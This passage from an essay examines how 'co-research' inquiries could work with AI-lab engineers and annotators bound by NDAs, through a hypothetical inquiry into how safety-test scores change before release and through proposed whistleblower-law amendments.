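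Researchers can also protect people by deleting their names once they have finished questioning them, as NASA does with pilots' reports. They should decide before they begin when they will delete recordings, because destroying them after hearing about a lawsuit or investigation could be a crime. But deletion makes the published account harder to believe, since nobody can check it later. Allavena could challenge the Italian researchers' claims about co-research because so many of their papers survived.

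### Checking the story some other way

The inquiry still has the engineer's claim that her lab tested one version of the model and released another. The people running the inquiry might be able to confirm that claim without asking readers to trust her.

The safest evidence for the engineer is something the company has already published. A system card may date the test to February, and the release notes may show that the company updated the model in March. Any reader can compare the two. She would tell the researchers where to look, much as former moderators did for the map of African contractors. The researchers should save copies in case the company edits the pages. But the two dates can't prove that nobody repeated the test in April, and a model that the company uses only internally may leave no public trace.

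A second account from inside the company could fill that gap, provided it doesn't come from the same rumour. The researchers could ask another engineer an open question, such as how her team prepared for the release, without mentioning what they had already heard. If she brought up the February test herself, that would be much stronger evidence than if she agreed with a summary of her colleague's account. The researchers would have to give up some of Alquati's practice of sharing one worker's account with the next, at least until both were recorded. A second person would also be taking a risk, and the company could look for people who fit either description.

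The researchers could instead show all their evidence to one outsider whom readers trust, who would then say publicly whether it supports the claim. In the Boston College case, a judge read the interviews in private and ordered the college to hand over 85 of them. The appeals judges read them again, found that several contained nothing relevant, and cut the number to 11. Even a conscientious outsider with full access can get it badly wrong, so a second one is worth having. For the engineer's story, the outsider would have to understand test records, have no ties to the lab, and have a legal right to see the records. The legal right is the hardest condition to meet. A lawyer advising the engineer might have it, but vouching publicly for the engineer could put the confidentiality of their conversations at risk.

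An inquiry can't always make a claim convincing without exposing its source. If only one engineer knows that nobody repeated a test, and no document outside the company supports her claim, any account detailed enough to convince readers will probably also lead the company to her. The inquiry may have to leave the claim out of its report and help her take it to a regulator, who can demand the test records without having to say who suggested looking at them.

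## Which features of co-research survive an NDA?

An inquiry shouldn't ask people to break promises that a court would enforce. Each of the seven features therefore survives if engineers and annotators could practise it without breaching a valid agreement. They may still be free to do some things their NDAs prohibit, because an American employer generally can't enforce a term that forbids employees to discuss their hours with one another.

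A feature survives if participants bound by an NDA could still do roughly what the Italians intended, and fails if what they could still do would no longer serve that purpose. Most features fall between the two.

| Feature | Main obstacle | Engineers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared authorship | Reprisal | Altered: they write and edit, but seldom sign | Survives, often under pseudonyms |
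| Access without the employer's permission | Access | Altered: researchers can reach people but not records | Survives |
| Group discussion | Contract and reprisal | Altered: no confidential facts in the room | Survives in small groups |
| Detailed description of the work | Contract | Fails for technical work | Altered: pace and workload, but not the material |
| Long duration | Reprisal | Altered: short sittings around each release | Altered: long contact, short projects |
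| Return of findings | Contract | Altered: different findings go to different people | Survives for working conditions |
| Link to action | Reprisal | Altered: bargaining over test time, reports on dangers | Altered: they can press the contractor, but not the AI company |

### Authorship and access

An NDA is unlikely to stop an engineer from writing a question or arguing about what a published system card means. She has more to fear from how her employer would react to seeing her name on the result. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, mentions a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Engineers are evidently willing to sign alongside hundreds of colleagues, but in a group of eight, current staff would probably want to write and edit without signing.

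Annotators have already shown in the Data Workers' Inquiry that they can be authors, with or without their real names.

A worker who can't sign the report, and whose questions a lawyer may strike out, can still be an author if she has power over the text. She doesn't need to sign the report to change its question or stop its publication. Without any such power, she would be more of an anonymous consultant than an author, as a sceptic could argue.

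Researchers don't need a company's permission to meet an engineer in a café, but they would need it to see the test records. The law also gives little protection to an engineer who shares confidential information at such a meeting. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

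The OpenAI dismissals are the best argument that even this reduced access doesn't really exist. If Korbak's and Balesni's accounts are right, neither permission nor careful editing protected them, and an engineer without permission should expect worse. Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

However, Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An inquiry that excluded all technical material would avoid that kind of dispute, though the company might still object to the meeting itself.

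Researchers can still reach annotators who are bound by NDAs. Miceli and colleagues recruited through relationships they had built over years, and contractors had no say in the recruitment. But this approach mostly reaches people whom organisers already know.

### Talking together and describing the work

Group discussion helps people judge whether what they have seen matters, which they often can't tell alone. But each added member is another person who could expose the group. Suppose every member has a 3 percent chance of doing so, for instance by leaving a message open on a work laptop. With eight members, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 percent. With forty, it is about 70 percent. Splitting forty annotators into groups of five doesn't make a slip less likely, but each slip then exposes five people instead of forty.

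An engineer with a concern may not need to meet with other workers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) mentions Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets AI company insiders anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. This is probably the better choice for a worry about a particular model. But an expert can answer only the question the engineer thought to ask, whereas a colleague might mention that his team had also lost a week of testing. Engineers could meet to compare deadlines, staffing and published documents without discussing test results.

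An NDA restricts detailed description more than any other feature of co-research, at least for engineers. The foundry workers at Mirafiori could say how many engine blocks they cleaned and which machines made the noise. A test engineer's equivalent account would include the names of the tests, the scores and the model versions, all of which her NDA covers. Asking her to describe an imaginary lab doesn't help, because invented details are of little use and real ones would still be disclosures.

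She can still use her general professional knowledge, which courts don't normally treat as a trade secret. She could explain how labs usually run such tests and where a result might change. This is useful, but it describes her occupation in general, not her particular workplace.

Annotators keep more of this feature because much of what affects their ratings is working conditions. They can describe their targets and how often the rules change, but they can't repeat the rules or the conversations they judged.

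### Time, findings and action

Alquati wanted outside researchers to stay long enough to form lasting ties. For an engineer, each extra month of contact raises the risk of exposure, and a company that finds out late can still punish her for the earliest contact. She might manage an hour with the researchers before and after each release.

For annotators, the end of an assignment may disrupt co-research more than secrecy does. The Data Workers' Inquiry dealt with this by combining short research projects with long-term relationships. Miceli and colleagues report that a second round of the Essen moderators' inquiry is under way and will extend beyond Europe. A series of short projects lacks the rootedness Alquati wanted, but asking the same questions at every release could show that test periods were shrinking, which a single summer of discussions would not show.

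Because the Olivetti practice of passing each account on to the next person could breach an NDA, the inquiry has to divide its findings:

- Participants and their colleagues get the findings about working conditions.
- A regulator gets any serious danger, from the engineer herself and through her own lawyer.
- The public gets whatever readers can check, along with working conditions that don't identify anyone.

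The most important finding may never get back to the workers who supplied it, because a regulator who opens an investigation is unlikely to brief a workers' group on its progress. The agreements leave no good way around this. Annotators lose less, since almost everything their inquiry may collect concerns their own working conditions.

The same distinction applies to action. Engineers can bargain together for more testing time, but addressing a danger requires someone who can demand the records. California's Attorney General can do this, and according to Nolan issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals.

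An inquiry could find out from engineers how many days a safety test needs, which a petition with 394 signatures can't show. Engineers already act collectively without an inquiry; they sign petitions and once threatened to leave OpenAI together. Annotators are in a weaker position. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that NDAs and limited organising networks often kept participants from turning their analyses into wider political action. Raters can ask a contractor for paid time to read new rules, but the contractor doesn't decide whether to release the model.

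### An invented inquiry into test results

A hypothetical Californian lab tests a model in February and releases it in April. Eight of its engineers want to find out how test results change between the first run and the release decision, and so do forty raters who grade models' answers for a Californian contractor. The raters are the contractor's employees, which gives them more legal protection than freelance raters or raters in Nairobi would have.

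A union hosts the inquiry, with help from two outside researchers and a lawyer. Each participant also gets an hour with her own separate lawyer, even if she has nothing to report, so that nobody can use the list of who went to identify those who do.

A test result can improve while the model stays the same. Suppose the model gives safe answers to 71 of 100 questions in the first run. The test team then drops 20 of the questions the model failed, because they look badly written. The score is now 71 out of 80, or 89 percent. If the contractor's grading rules also become more lenient, the score may rise again. Each change might be reasonable, but readers of the system card see only the final number.

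The engineers and the raters draft their questions separately, and the outsiders add two. The project's lawyer then goes through all ten.

| Proposed question | Who wrote it | The lawyer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| How many days did your team ask for to run its safety tests, and how many did it get? | Engineers | Keeps it |
| Which scores changed before the release decision, and by how much? | Engineers | Removes it: confidential results |
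| Who overruled a request to repeat a test? | Engineers | Rewrites it: "What happens to your deadlines if you ask for more time?" |
| Has anyone told you to change how you reported a result? | Engineers | Removes it: a matter for the participant's own lawyer |
| How long do you get to judge one answer? | Raters | Keeps it |
| How often did the rules change last month, and did anyone pay you to read them? | Raters | Keeps it |
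| What did the old and new rules say? | Raters | Removes it: client's confidential material |
| Which answers did you have to grade again? | Raters | Rewrites it: "Does work that you redo count towards your target?" |
| What do system cards say about the date and version of each test? | Outsiders | Keeps it |
| Whose model were you rating? | Outsiders | Removes it: the client's identity |

The engineers started the inquiry to answer the second question, but the lawyer is right to remove it. The inquiry's evidence about changing scores will now have to be indirect.

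Participants sort their answers before they speak, because a researcher can't forget what he has heard. Each of them has a sheet with four headings:

- **Public.** An outsider could find this in a published source. The researchers record the source and never the participant.
- **Working conditions.** This concerns her own pay, hours, workload, staffing or treatment, and she can say it without giving a test result, a client's name or the wording of a rule. The researchers record it.
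- **Fit for a protected report.** She has reason to believe that the company broke the law, or that there is a danger serious enough for the law to protect her report. The researchers record nothing, and she takes it to her own lawyer.
- **Not to be collected.** This is everything else, including users' conversations.

If a participant's answer fits two headings, she consults her lawyer before the researchers write any of it down. The researchers also don't record who skipped which question, since that would create a list of people with something to hide.

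| What the participant knows | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The system card gives no date for the test | Public |
| An engineer's team asked for ten days and got four | Working conditions |
| The team dropped 20 questions, which the lab's published safety procedure forbids | Fit for a protected report |
| The team dropped 20 questions, and no published procedure mentions this | Not to be collected |
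| A rater's rules changed four times in March, and nobody paid her to read them | Working conditions |
| The new rules accept answers that the old ones marked unsafe | Not to be collected |

The two answers about dropped questions describe the same act, but one may be evidence that the lab broke California's AI law, because the lab had published a promise not to do it. An engineer who had read only her NDA wouldn't know this, which is a good reason to give every participant a lawyer.

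The last answer may be the most useful fact about safety in the inquiry. Unless the change broke a law, the rater probably has no protected way to report it either.

The engineers can still use their general knowledge. They write a checklist for reading any lab's system card: when the test was run, which version of the model was tested, whether anyone repeated the test on the released version, and how many questions the team dropped. The outsiders apply the checklist to five labs, so that their choice of lab doesn't show where the engineers work. They find 60 tests. The system cards give a date for 22 of them, the exact version for nine and a repeat for three, and don't mention dropped questions for any. The outsiders publish this under their own names, without mentioning the engineers.

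The raters publish a report as a group and name their contractor. They typically get three minutes per answer. For 31 of the 40 raters, the rules changed at least three times in a month, and 27 had redone work that didn't count towards their targets. They ask for paid reading time.

The engineers publish nothing about their lab because there are only eight of them, and a detail like "asked for ten days and got four" would identify one team. Instead, they use what they learned to write a letter requesting a minimum test period and a written reason whenever a manager shortens it. The union sends the letter to the lab.

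Nobody outside the lab learns about the 71 or the 89 percent. The raters don't know whose model they graded, so nobody can connect the new rules with the new score. If an engineer took the dropped questions to the Attorney General, the researchers don't know and can't report it. They have found that a score could change without readers noticing and that the people doing the work were short of time, but they can't establish that this score changed.

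The outsiders could have read five system cards without help, but they might not have thought to look for dropped questions, and they would have had no reason to ask raters about repeated work.

### Is it still co-research?

Alquati gives co-research two defining characteristics. The research must itself be a practical activity that changes relations of power. It must also be a cooperation between people whose research skills differ at the outset, in which the professionals get no extra political authority. (He noted that the second idea pleased very few people.)

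The raters' project fits co-research well because they wrote most of their own questions, interviewed one another, and are using the results against the contractor. If they had only filled in a form that outsiders wrote, it would have been a survey, even if the outsiders were sympathetic.

The engineers' part is more doubtful as co-research. Writing the questions and the checklist was real cooperation. But if the engineers never sent their letter, the main result would be an audit of company documents by outsiders. And if most of the effort went into private meetings with lawyers, the project would have become a whistleblowing service. Its users would not be investigating anything together, and officials who had taken no part in the research would decide what to do with it. Alquati objected to the same separation between research and decision-making in ordinary workers' inquiries.

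The invented project is co-research into the conditions under which people test models, with an audit and a legal referral service attached. It doesn't cover the dangers themselves, because participants have to stop sharing an answer once it reveals a confidential danger. It might still count as an early stage, as Olivetti perhaps was.

The name matters because of what people agree to when they join. An engineer may take a risk for a project that she helps to control and that might win her team more time, but she might not take it for a survey. Alquati also held that an organisation that exploits its members, even for common ends, isn't communist. Safety researchers would fail the same test if they privately thought that a warning justified the loss of one engineer's career.

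### What would bring the lost features back?

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help with some of them. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify gaps in it, and several of the amendments they propose match features of co-research quite closely.

The bill protects someone who assists an investigation, but not someone who helps another person make a disclosure. Amending it to protect that helper would be useful for group discussion, because two engineers could work out together whether one of them should go to a regulator, and the one who only helped would have less to fear.

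Another amendment would delete the condition that a company has "failed to appropriately respond" to a danger. An engineer who knows about one test may not know how the rest of the company responded, and the present wording would penalise her for that.

Shared authorship depends more on the agreements people sign. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under its ban on such terms, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty, but companies keep writing them.

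Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban for AI companies. It would cover agreements that discourage protected reports, so it wouldn't necessarily free an engineer to put her name on a critical study. Google's new contracts do more to allow this, at least for new staff, because they no longer include a lifetime ban on criticism.

Long-term co-research would be easier if engineers had less to lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. The bill offers double back pay to people who face retaliation, but a court might not count shares that an engineer had yet to earn. The amendments would count those shares and would let foreign staff stay and work in the country while their complaints were pending.

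They would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, as California already does. This would help someone who makes a single report, but in a two-year inquiry a company could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to punish a worker.

None of this would stop a contractor from quietly dropping a rater. A guaranteed minimum of work, written into the contract between the AI company and the contractor, would probably protect her better. One amendment would protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Gitau and colleagues had outside evaluators in mind, but a rater might also qualify if her agreement with the contractor counts. The amendment would not help researchers working without the employer's permission.

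Detailed description is the hardest feature to restore. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosures, including those to the research community, if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They concede that American law has no precedent for letting employees go directly to the public. LawAI suggests a compromise for companies worried about trade secrets, in which the law would protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle sensitive material. That limit would be sensible for model weights and attack methods, but it would not protect the discussions that co-research depends on.

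There seems to be much less reason to keep the date of a safety test secret. If the law required labs to print the date, the model version and the number of dropped questions beside every published result, these facts would move from "not to be collected" to "public". The eight engineers could then discuss them with anyone, including the researchers and the raters.
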